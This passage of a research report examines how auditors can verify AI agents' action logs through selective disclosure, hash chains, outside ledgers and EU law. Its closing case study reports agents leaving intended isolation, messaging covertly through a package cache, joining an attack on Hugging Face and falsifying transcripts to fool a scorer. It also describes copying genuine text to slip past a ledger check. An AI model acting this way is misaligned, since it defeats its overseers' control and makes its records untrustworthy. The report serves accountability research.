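The first term in Rhodes and Kang's formula covers broken cryptography and is negligible. The other three are the probabilities that an action is not logged, that a step uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. These depend on how well the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them. The formula is useful mainly because it separates mathematical guarantees from what an auditor would have to inspect.

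The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. An insurer that runs its own recorder holds that key and can sign a log with any amount in it. The design therefore protects the insurer from its agent, but it protects the regulator from the insurer only if someone else runs the recorder. The rule ensures that every payment has an entry, but the entry can still be wrong. A faulty effector could report 7,350 euros to the recorder and then send 73,500 to the bank.

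*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of entry in such a log: what the agent reported about its own tool calls, and results from a separate program that ran the tool. When an agent makes a claim to another agent, it attaches log entries as evidence. The receiver's software classes the claim as proven only if the supporting entries come from a source other than the agent making the claim. Otherwise the claim is unproven, or failed if the evidence contradicts it. Signing the message isn't enough, because an agent can sign a false claim.

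An agent can name its own calls, so it could ask a person to approve reading a file and name that request "refund-81-approved". Ghosh's software therefore checks what the agent asked the person to approve. The approval reference in entry 5 needs the same check, because an auditor who sees only the reference doesn't know what the claims handler agreed to.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents, isn't meant to check whether a message is true, and it accepted all 712 lies. The ten lies that Ghosh's system accepted all relied on outdated evidence. An agent ran tests that passed, the code then changed and the tests failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. An insurer could similarly cite an approval that the claims handler later withdrew.

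These results depend on an honest signer, which is the program that keeps the log and signs the messages. Ghosh suggests running it under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different "trust domain". Only a different trust domain would help an outside auditor, and only if a separate organisation controlled it.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues measured how much a second writer helps. They kept a ledger outside the harness, recording at two points that the harness can't avoid. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every process start and file change. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

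Giving the ledger to a reader made little difference. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of evidence with independent support rose by 5.3 percentage points in one set of runs and fell by 1.4 in another. The model mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which shows that the agent wrote them but not that they are true.

Mechanically comparing the record with the ledger worked far better. One check looks for omissions, which are ledger items missing from the record, and the other looks for additions or changes, which are record items not in the ledger. Together they found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed. The table shows two further tests in which the software received one record at a time, as an auditor would.

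| | New records in five formats | Runs with another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Added text found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Changed text found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Missing text found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean records wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The false-alarm figures in the first column are too low because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions after seeing those records. With only the earlier exceptions, the software flagged 37 of the 115. They finalized all the rules for the second column before the runs began, so those figures are more reliable. In 15 of the 84 clean runs, where no one had tampered with the record, the software also reported tool calls that the SWE-agent harness had left out.

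In the second test, the software found 97 percent of the alterations, while the best reader without a ledger found half. These results aren't directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues never asked the readers to look for alterations using the ledger.

In another test, a language model studied the rules and tried to insert false text that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A stricter check, which lets each item in the ledger account for only one passage, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. In an insurer's log, the looser check could let someone copy a genuine "approved" from one payment to another.

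The ledger could still miss the error in entry 5. If the model's payment request was for 73,500 euros and the harness logged 7,350, the model's reply in the ledger would reveal the change. But if the request was for 7,350 and the payment tool added a zero, the model's traffic would match the false record. The other part of the ledger records that the tool ran and whether it reported an error, but not the order it sent to the bank. To catch this, the second writer would also have to log that order.

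Dai and colleagues treat the harness as untrusted and assume that the operator, which keeps the ledger, is honest. An auditor of the insurer can't assume that, so they looked for evidence outside the operator's control. The model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep the client's medical details and the insurer's instructions. If the insurer asks the provider to delete its prompts, it also loses this independent evidence.

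### Inputs that were false from the start

A second writer can accurately record false information. Dai and colleagues tested this with a program that changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false pass then appeared in both the record and the ledger's copy of the model's traffic, and it misled a language model that could consult the ledger. Only the other part of the ledger exposed the change, because it had logged the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide, and it raised no false alarms in 14 runs without the change.

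Most of what the insurer's agent reads comes with nothing like an exit code to check it against. Suppose the client sent a forged hospital bill for 7,350 euros. The agent reads it correctly, the claims handler approves the claim, and the bank pays exactly 7,350 euros. The bank's receipt, a notarised session, an attested program and an outside ledger would all agree with entry 5. The TLSNotary project acknowledges a similar limit, that it doesn't solve the "oracle problem", the difficulty of getting reliable facts about the outside world into a computer system. To discover the forgery, somebody would have to ask the hospital for its own record of the treatment.

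## How can an auditor tell that entries are missing?

Suppose the agent made a second payment on the afternoon of entry 5, for 12,000 euros, which is over the cap. The bank could confirm the amount, but only if the auditor knew to ask about it. The auditor might not know about the payment for any of three reasons. The clerk could have left it out of the disclosure even though the log contains it, somebody with the signing key could have deleted it from the log, or the writer might never have logged it.

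An honest insurer can use a proof about the log to rule out an omission by the clerk. It can rule out a deletion with the help of an older checkpoint that someone else holds. Neither method can detect a payment that was never logged, so showing that the log contains every relevant event (log completeness) requires evidence from outside the log.

### Do all eight entries respect the cap?

Say the reinsurer asks whether all eight entries of the original afternoon respect the cap. Let *P*(*m*) = 1 mean that entry *m* is either not a payment or a payment of at most 10,000 euros. The claim is then

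*P*(*m*₁) = *P*(*m*₂) = … = *P*(*m*₈) = 1,

where *m*₁ to *m*₈ are the entries under the signed root *R*.

The insurer could open the amount in entry 5 and supply *H*₆, *H*₇₈ and *H*₁₂₃₄, the hashes that connect the entry to *R*. This proof would verify, but it would only show that at least one entry under *R* is within the cap. The three hashes hide the other seven entries. If entry 6 were the payment of 12,000 euros instead of the bank's confirmation, *H*₆ would have a different value, but it would look just as random to the reinsurer.

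The insurer therefore has to account for every entry, and the reinsurer has to know how many there are. The writer can fix the number by signing it together with the root. It can also give every entry an amount field with a Pedersen commitment, which contains 0 if the entry isn't a payment. The reinsurer then receives three things:

- eight commitments, which take 256 bytes
- the hashes that connect them to *R*, three for each entry, or 768 bytes in total
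- one combined range proof that all eight amounts lie between 0 and 10,000 euros, which takes 800 bytes by the formula of Gopalakrishna's library.

The whole answer takes about 1.8 kilobytes and doesn't reveal which entries are payments.

### Showing every match

Requests often concern only some of the entries. If the regulator asks for all payments, it can tell from the numbers on the disclosed entries that others exist, but not whether those are payments too. The insurer could disclose the action type in every entry, but the response would get longer as the log grows and would reveal what the agent did all day.

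A sorted Merkle tree lets an auditor check that no matching entries are missing. Suppose a court wants every entry about claim 4711 from a log of 1,024 entries. The writer has built another tree over the same entries, sorted by claim number, and signed its root too. The eight entries about claim 4711 are in positions 412 to 419. The insurer opens them and also shows the claim numbers in positions 411 and 420, which are 4709 and 4715. The court's software works out each position from the left and right turns on the path to the root, and so confirms that there is no room for a ninth entry. The ten leaves share most of their paths and need only ten further hashes, or 320 bytes. If 4709 and 4715 were direct neighbours, the same method would prove that the log contains nothing about claim 4711.

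The court has to trust that the writer sorted the entries correctly. A dishonest writer could put a ninth entry about claim 4711 among the claims numbered above 6000, where the court wouldn't look.

Another method stores a summary in every node of the tree. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call this Merkle aggregation. In a banking example, Crosby and Wallach use the highest transaction value below each node:

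*A*(parent) = max(*A*(left child), *A*(right child)).

In the insurer's log, entry 5 has the value 7,350 and the other entries have 0, so the value at the root is 7,350. The hashes cover these values, so nobody can change them later. If the reinsurer asks for all payments above 10,000 euros, the insurer can leave out every branch with a lower maximum, which here is the whole tree. To avoid revealing the highest amount, the writer could store a yes-or-no flag for "over the cap" instead.

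However, the writer could label the payment of 12,000 euros as 0, and the false value would propagate to the root. Crosby and Wallach warn that a label isn't guaranteed to be correct if nobody audits the event. In their system, whoever submits an event immediately checks its place in the log. Similarly, each of the insurer's clients could check the label on their own payment.

*Secure Audit Logs with Verifiable Excerpts* (Hartung, 2016) proposed a method that uses numbered categories. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* (Hartung, 2019) gives the details, using the example of a bank whose customer accuses it of fraud. The bank has to show the court every entry about that customer's account without showing entries about anyone else's.

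The writer assigns each entry to categories, such as "payments" and "claim 4711", and signs it together with its running number in each category. On a day with three payments, of 7,350, 1,200 and 430 euros, their numbers in "payments" are 1, 2 and 3. If the insurer leaves out the payment of 1,200 euros, the numbers jump from 1 to 3. If it leaves out the last payment, the remaining numbers have no gap. The writer therefore ends each day by signing a marker with the current total of every category that gained entries, and every excerpt must include all the markers so far. The marker gives a total of 3 payments, so an excerpt with only two fails the check.

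An excerpt of these three payments needs five signatures: three for the entries, one for the marker and one for the excerpt as a whole. After a year of daily markers, it would need more than 365. Each marker also lists the category names and totals, so a client would learn how much activity there was on other people's claims. Hartung leaves fixing this leak to future work. The insurer could at least use meaningless codes as category names.

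Hartung proves that an attacker who could pass off an incomplete excerpt as complete could also forge the underlying signatures. But the proof assumes that the attacker is an intruder who takes over an honest operator's computer. The operator changes its signing key at the end of each day and erases the old one, so the intruder can't re-sign earlier entries. A dishonest insurer could keep its old keys, then renumber and re-sign all the entries.

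A general zero-knowledge proof over every entry under *R*, like the one for the day's total, needs no sorting or categories. The program tests each entry against the court's request and returns the matches. This takes more computation, and the amount grows with the size of the whole log rather than the number of matches. The program can test only what the entries contain, so it would still miss a payment that the writer recorded as a letter.

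### Entries deleted after signing

If the insurer deletes the payment of 12,000 euros and signs a rebuilt tree, an auditor needs an earlier checkpoint to detect the deletion. The auditor also needs a consistency proof, which would show that the later log begins with exactly the entries of the earlier one. Comparing the two roots isn't enough, because every new entry changes the root.

Suppose the regulator received a checkpoint after entry 6 and another after entry 8. The trees of Crosby and Wallach have an empty place, □, where later entries will go, so the two roots are

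*R*₆ = *H*(*H*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *H*(*H*₅₆ ‖ □))

*R*₈ = *H*(*H*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *H*(*H*₅₆ ‖ *H*₇₈)).

The insurer sends *H*₁₂₃₄, *H*₅₆ and *H*₇₈. The regulator computes both roots from these three hashes and compares them with its checkpoints. If the insurer had changed or removed entry 5 in the meantime, *H*₅₆ would differ between the two trees, and no single value would produce both roots.

In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, such a proof was 1,200 to 2,500 bytes long for checkpoints between two and two million events apart.

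A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. If the insurer sends one every midnight, it can still delete the afternoon's payment at 11 p.m. In Crosby and Wallach's system, whoever submits an event receives a signed root and immediately passes it to auditors. The insurer could include a checkpoint in its letter to the client (entry 7), which would give the client evidence against any later change to the payment in entry 5.

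Some deletions are legitimate, for example when the insurer no longer has a reason to keep a client's data. Crosby and Wallach show how to prove that only permitted entries were deleted. The writer flags each entry that the operator must keep, and each node records whether any entry below it is flagged. When the insurer deletes a branch, it keeps the branch's hash and its "no flags" label. In a test with four million events, they deleted everything except the events from one computer, which left 1.92 percent of the events and a tree 2.29 percent of its original size. After deleting a branch, the insurer can no longer produce consistency proofs for checkpoints taken within it, so auditors must request those proofs before the deletion.

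### Different logs for different auditors

The insurer could also keep two logs and show each auditor a different one, which is called a split view. The reinsurer might see a log that contains the payment of 12,000 euros, while the regulator sees a log without it. Each log grows correctly from one checkpoint to the next, so both auditors' checks succeed.

The auditors can detect that the insurer gave them different logs by comparing checkpoints. If they hold two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the insurer, they can prove to a court that it signed contradictory logs. If the writer salts the entries, the comparison reveals only how many there are. The insurer can't merge the two logs later because it couldn't give both auditors a valid consistency proof.

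Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share checkpoints with each other, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Commercial timestamping services have used newspapers for this. *Right to History* provides consistency proofs for logs of agent actions, but its software doesn't yet compare roots with any outside party.

A witness, an outside party that also signs each checkpoint, can make a split view harder to maintain. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built a program that checks for such signatures in messages between agents. In their prototype, the log and the witness had separate keys, but the same people administered both. Alshammari and Bahsi note that real independence depends on whoever deploys the system, and that a logged message doesn't prove that anyone received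 it.

SCITT, which the IETF has published as RFC 9943, is a general architecture for having an outside service register signed statements. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts it to agents:

1. The operator's software writes a record of each "material action", such as a payment, a change to a contract or access to regulated data.
2. It gives the record a number, links it to the previous one by a hash, and signs it.
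3. An independent custodian checks the number, the link and the times. It rejects a record that arrives more than five minutes after the software captured the action.
4. The custodian adds the record to a log that permits no deletions and returns a signed receipt.

An auditor treats any gap in the numbering as a failure. The custodian must also show everyone the same log. The auditor can check the chain without seeing the records' contents, because each link depends only on the record's hash, the previous link, the time and the agent's identifier. But the draft stores an unsalted hash of the original value for each redacted field, so anyone who sees the record could guess a hidden amount.

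Once the custodian has a record, the insurer can't delete it alone. Emirdag concedes that the two could delete it together and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". The protection disappears if the operator acts as its own custodian.

According to the draft, a gap in the numbers should also reveal suppressed records even if an attacker controls the recording software. But a gap appears only if the software drops a record after numbering it. If it drops the payment earlier, the next record takes that number. Each agent identifier also has its own chain, so an insurer could make the payment under another identifier without leaving a gap in the first chain.

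The draft was one person's submission and expired on 15 October 2026. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a similar use of outside registration to prevent split views and stop operators from cutting off the end of a log.

### Payments that never entered the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no check of the operator's own records can rule out an unlogged action. An auditor can judge a claim such as "every payment by the agent respected the cap" to be supported, contradicted or undecidable.

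The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never records an action that didn't happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a bank, accurately record everything that passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records, that fits these assumptions. The auditor uses a rule to turn records into a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim holds and "contradicted" only in worlds where it fails.

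The central lemma concerns two worlds in which the auditor reads the same records, but a claim holds in one and fails in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

The insurer's log would be the same whether the agent made only the payment of 7,350 euros or also made one of 12,000 euros that the software never logged. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't support the claim about the cap.

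The paper's coverage corollary generalises this. If a violating action can always be added without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, a sound rule never returns "supported". That verdict would be wrong if the claim fails. If the claim holds, there is a possible second world with one more action, which violates the policy and which the audited party leaves out of its records. The auditor reads the same records in both worlds, so the lemma applies. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the submitted entries don't change this.

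A bank statement listing every transfer from the agent's account would differ between the two worlds, so the corollary would no longer rule out support. The corollary still applies if the agent can pay from an account the auditor doesn't know about.

### Why refuting is easier than supporting

A single transfer of 12,000 euros on the bank statement refutes the claim about the cap, even if every other record is missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation. When a violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, refuting the claim also requires a complete record of approvals for that period.

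*Auditable Claims* illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. Before the agent sends an email with an attachment outside the firm, the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs its emails, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The claim is that every outside email with an attachment in March met the policy.

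| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | all three logs agree, and a person approved the email beforehand | meets the policy |
| tx-23 | the gateway delivered it; the user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete approval log has no approval | violates the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
| tx-31 | the firm lost the approval log for that hour | undecidable |
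| one more email | the gateway delivered it from the agent's account; the agent's signed log doesn't mention it | undecidable |

The last email shows that an auditor who finds a missing entry may still not know who was responsible, because people could use the agent's account too. An insurer could avoid this by giving its agent a bank account that no employee uses.

The auditor should compare the log with the bank statement in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger. If a transfer appears on the statement but not in the log, the log is missing an entry. Financial auditors have long used this method, tracing third-party confirmations into a company's books.

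If the log contains Pedersen commitments, the reinsurer can compare totals without seeing individual payments. For example, if the insurer proves that the day's three logged payments add up to 8,980 euros, but the bank certifies that 20,980 euros left the agent's account, then 12,000 euros in payments are missing from the log.

If the bank won't provide a statement, the regulator can ask clients what they received and demand an inclusion proof from the insurer for each payment. If 1 percent of the payments are missing from the log, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the regulator draws the sample from the clients' records, because a sample from the insurer's log could never include an unlogged payment.

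### What redaction does to the verdict

*Auditable Claims* doesn't consider redacted records, so this step is an inference from its lemma. An auditor who receives a redacted log bases the verdict on the visible fields and hashes. Two worlds can therefore look the same to the auditor even if their full logs differ. Suppose the claim holds in world *w*₁ and fails in world *w*₀, and no practical test can tell the two redacted logs apart with an advantage of more than ε. If the auditor's rule wrongly says "supported" in *w*₀ with a probability of at most δ, then

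Pr["supported" in *w*₁] ≤ δ + ε.

If a redaction hides the difference between a true claim and a false one, a rule that rarely supports the false claim will also rarely support the true one. For example, with a salted hash in the amount field, the auditor can't tell 7,350 euros from 12,000, and so can't decide whether the claim about the cap is true.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor tell the cases apart again, because the insurer can't produce a valid range proof for 12,000 euros. The proof hides the amount but shows that it is within the range. It can't reveal that a payment is missing from the log, because a missing payment changes neither the root nor the proof.

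The insurer can also avoid being refuted by withholding an entry. The logged payment of 12,000 euros contradicts its claim, but if the insurer withholds that entry, the verdict is only "undecidable" unless the bank or the client provides evidence.

The paper asks auditors to name the missing record whenever they return "undecidable". If the gaps are visible, the regulator can name the field or entry it needs. If the log uses a transparent signature or contains decoys, the regulator may not be able to tell whether there is anything to request.

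### How far to trust the model

The model leaves out bank mistakes and entries invented by operators, both of which can happen in practice. Including them would add possible worlds, but it wouldn't weaken the coverage corollary. An auditor who can't rule out an unlogged payment in the model still can't rule it out when there are more worlds to consider.

Verdicts of "contradicted" are less reliable. If the bank mistakenly booked another customer's 12,000-euro transfer to the agent's account, an auditor who trusted the statement would wrongly accuse the insurer. The auditor should therefore look for a second source, such as the recipient's bank, before reaching that verdict. Another assumption of the model is that an approval under a person's account came from that person, which is false if someone else used their unlocked computer.

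How independent a writer is depends on who is being audited. In the email example, the firm's own staff run the mail gateway and the authorization server, but they work on different teams from the one that runs the agent. That separation may be enough for a firm checking one of its own teams. For a regulator that doesn't trust the firm as a whole, all three logs come from the audited party, so none of them can support the claim.

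The assumption that operators never invent actions is reasonable for entries that count against them, but an invented entry can also help the operator. In the example with the bank's total, the insurer could hide the shortfall of 12,000 euros by logging two invented payments of 6,000 euros, each within the cap, so that the totals match. Comparing individual payments would still reveal the two that the bank never made and the one that the insurer never logged.

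*Auditable Claims* also stresses that its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. To support a claim about all payments, the auditor needs something like a gateway that no payment can bypass. The bank could provide this by refusing any order from the agent that lacks a custodian's receipt. Emirdag's draft would allow this because it has separate record types for initiating and executing a payment. The insurer's software could register the order first and attach the receipt when it sends the order to the bank. Every payment the agent made through that bank would then leave a record outside the insurer's control. Steps that stay within the insurer would still have no such record.

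## Is partial disclosure enough to hold an AI operator to account?

Partial disclosure is enough to check a precise rule, provided that someone other than the operator chose the rule and the records. It is not enough to investigate an incident when nobody yet knows what to look for. European law gives some authorities access to far more than selected fields, but it doesn't require operators to make their logs provable.

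### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logging for high-risk systems, but not signatures, hash chains or proofs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Two technical standards on logging were close to approval in September 2026 and may add detail.

The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The new date for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The insurer's agent may never be covered, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and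 health insurance but not the payment of claims.

Where Article 12 applies, the Act also requires the provider of a system and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to the logs. The operator could therefore have lawfully deleted the entry for a payment by the time a regulator asks about it a year later.

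The amendment gives stronger powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office directly supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into very large online platforms. It can order access and explanations, inspect premises, copy records, and require an operator to retain data. An operator that doesn't comply faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. The Office can also fine operators for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which matters for selective disclosure because an answer can be true in every field and still omit something important. An insurer that builds its agent on another company's model would answer to a national authority instead.

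The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets operators use and share only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and keep it no longer than necessary. That favours selective disclosure, since the reinsurer doesn't need a client's medical history to check a cap. *Mandato* presents hash commitments as a way to meet this requirement, although it calls its legal mapping indicative. The GDPR still covers the hashed data, because an insurer that keeps the salts can link each hash to a client. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so an erasure request would be a weak excuse for destroying the salts of a disputed payment.

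Under the eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, shows the correct date and that the data haven't changed since. They also presume that data under a qualified seal, an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature, are intact and come from that organisation. Anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. Courts don't make these presumptions for ordinary signatures and timestamps, but they can't reject them as evidence merely because they are electronic.

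If the insurer puts a qualified timestamp on the root of its log, the presumption covers the root. The court still has to accept the hashes that connect the amount in entry 5 to that root. The timestamp also gives the court no reason to presume that the amount was right, since a false figure can be timestamped too.

### More checks by more people

The main argument for partial disclosure is that the alternative is often no access. The insurer can't hand its clients' medical details to a reinsurer and won't give its settlement instructions to a rival's auditor. If it can prove a single fact without revealing the rest, it has fewer grounds to refuse.

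Partial disclosure also makes it possible to check every entry. Checking that one payment is within a cap takes about two milliseconds on the processor that Gopalakrishna used, so a reinsurer could check a million payments in just over half an hour. A person reading one entry a minute without a break would need almost two years. The reinsurer could run its check every night, and each client could check their own payment.

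These benefits depend on checking the right property. Valid proofs about the cap don't show whether the agent treated clients fairly, no matter how many there are, and a large number of successful checks could give a false impression of thorough oversight.

### Who chooses the question

An operator that chooses which predicates to prove can break rules and still pass an audit using only true statements. Suppose the insurer has twenty rules and breaks each one in one month out of ten, independently of the others. It follows all twenty in only about 12 percent of months (0.9²⁰). But if it can choose any five rules and prove that it followed them, it will almost always find five.

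The wording of a rule matters too. If the cap applies to single payments, an agent can split 12,000 euros into two payments of 6,000 and every proof will verify. A cap on the total for each claim would catch this.

*Auditable Claims* proposes fixing four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. This follows the practice of financial auditors, who check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting an engagement. The method prevents an operator from changing these terms after seeing the verdict, but it doesn't ensure that the terms were well chosen.

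Making a claim precise enough to check can also narrow it, as the paper's own example shows. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails with attachments in March, under version 3 of one policy, and it counts approval of a whole batch. Each change is reasonable, but a customer who read only the original promise might be surprised by what the audit left out. An operator that rewrites its own claim can narrow it until it is true.

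Critics of limited access also argue that investigators have to look for conduct that nobody thought to define. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the related argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings and how its developers built it. An auditor who receives answers to fixed predicates has even less freedom, because auditors with query access can at least choose the inputs.

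### A test case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An August 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, allows a rough test of this criticism. In July, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in environments that were meant to be isolated. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI.

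The researchers had far more access than any method in the earlier sections would provide. They read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI set the dates, agreed to seven questions and could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it themselves.

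OpenAI's choice of records turned out to matter. The table shows how the picture changed as it supplied more.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Share of the activity covered | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | signs of known steps in the intrusion | about 30%, as later checks showed | too little for confident conclusions |
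| 5–6 August | the same 285 | the same | about 30% | how agents reasoned about ethics, and what kinds of messages they sent |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | mainly a search for the message board's address | a bit over 90% | how large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

For the first selection, OpenAI, as the operator, in effect wrote a predicate that picked out transcripts containing known signs of the attack, and it missed most of the activity. An honest operator can also choose the wrong filter. OpenAI doesn't appear to have chosen this one in bad faith, as it invited the researchers back twice and METR calls the company very forthcoming.

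The falsified transcripts are the clearest example of something nobody had thought to define. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed ways to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contain such changes. All the changes the researchers found were small tests.

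The earlier searches for deception had missed this because they looked for attempts to deceive people or evade security checks, and these agents tried to fool a scorer. A signature on the transcripts would not have helped, because the logging software would have signed the false output.

Predicates fixed before July might not have been enough. The agents needed the package store to install software, but they also used it to reach the internet. A log of their direct connections could therefore have shown only the permitted destination, satisfying a sensible-looking rule such as "agents connect only to the package store". A rule against messages between agents would have had to detect messages written as folder names in the store's cache.

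The search that finally found nearly all the agents looked for the cache's address followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages so that the messages would appear first in a list. Any program could check that predicate, but nobody could have written it before discovering that agents did this. Predicates fixed in advance might have raised an alarm, but they would not have explained the incident.

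This is one extreme case, and most audits will concern more routine matters. It also shows that full access has limits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR can't rule out that it missed more serious deception.

The researchers had to trace a random sample of messages back to their authors to discover that they had only a minority of the relevant transcripts. Methods from the earlier sections, namely a signed list of all the runs with a checkpoint held outside OpenAI, would have shown them at once how many transcripts they hadn't received.

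The report also suggests a way to handle redactions. OpenAI allowed it to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but the first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers thus get a partial disclosure and the judgement of someone who saw the withheld material. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. They wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that laws should require it for incidents above a certain severity.

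### Fixing the rules and widening access in stages

For routine checks, the regulator or the reinsurer should write and sign the predicates. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs them, which protects the operator from its own agent, but an outside auditor needs a signature from a party outside the operator. That signature should cover the predicate, its version, the period, the fields that must stay visible, and the consequences of a refusal. The insurer can then propose changes but can't replace a rule unnoticed.

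The auditor could also commit to some secret spot checks in advance. At the start of the month it publishes *H*(salt ‖ list of checks), and at the end it reveals the salt and the list. The insurer can't prepare for these checks, but it can confirm that the auditor chose them before seeing the results. The rules should be public from the start, because penalising an operator for breaking a secret rule would be unfair.

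When a check fails, the auditor needs a right to see more. In July, METR set out what a thorough investigation of an agent's misbehaviour might require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Narrower first inquiries could provide basic facts sooner. For the insurer, the stages might look like this:

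| Stage | What the auditor receives | What triggers the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | proofs for all payments, the number of entries, and checkpoints | a failed or refused proof, a mismatch with the bank, a complaint, or a random draw |
| Single entry | every field of the entry and its neighbours, with their salts | the fields don't explain the problem |
| Whole period | all entries in full, read in a secure room | signs of altered records, or of conduct that no rule covers |
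| Open investigation | interviews, outside records, and a copy of the agent to test | |

The triggers have to be binding. OpenAI chose to widen the researchers' access, and another operator might have stopped after the first visit. All the triggers except the random draw depend on somebody noticing a problem, so without the draw, conduct that no rule covers could stay at the routine stage forever.

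Later stages are possible only if the hidden values and their salts still exist. Without the salt, even an honest insurer can't show that the prompt text it produces is the one the writer hashed. A dishonest insurer could delete the salts to avoid further disclosure and claim to have lost them, so an independent custodian should hold an encrypted copy of the values and salts.

The insurer can split the decryption key *k* so that no single party can use it. It picks a random number *a* and computes three shares modulo a large prime:

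*k* + *a*, *k* + 2*a*, *k* + 3*a*.

The insurer keeps the first share, the regulator gets the second and the custodian gets the third. Any two shares are enough to compute *k*, but one alone reveals nothing about it. The regulator and the custodian, for example, can compute *k* = 3(*k* + 2*a*) − 2(*k* + 3*a*) and open the record without the insurer. The regulator should open a few deposits at random to check that the insurer hasn't deposited nonsense. The custodian also has to delete its copy when the retention period ends or a client has a valid claim to erasure. This arrangement therefore adds work, and the custodian's copy is another place from which data could leak.

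### When a proof fails or the operator refuses

A proof can fail without a violation, for example because the software has a bug or the insurer used an old version of the predicate. The insurer should get a short, fixed time, say two working days, to supply a valid proof or open the field to the auditor. After that, the inquiry moves to the next stage.

The penalty for refusing to answer must be at least as high as the penalty for the violation, or the refusal must lead to access that reveals the violation anyway. If the penalty for breaking the cap is 100,000 euros and the penalty for refusing to answer is 20,000, an insurer that knows it broke the cap will refuse. Access is better than a higher penalty because it doesn't punish an insurer that refused for a legitimate reason, such as protecting a client's privacy. A neutral expert could read the field and report only whether the insurer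 kept the rule.

If the operator has lost a record, *Auditable Claims* classes the claim as "undecidable" and the loss as a separate record-keeping fault. This prevents an auditor from treating a failed hard disk as proof of an illegal payment. The paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. If only the operator could have recorded the fact, the operator is the natural choice, since otherwise it would benefit from keeping poor records.

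### Delegation across several firms

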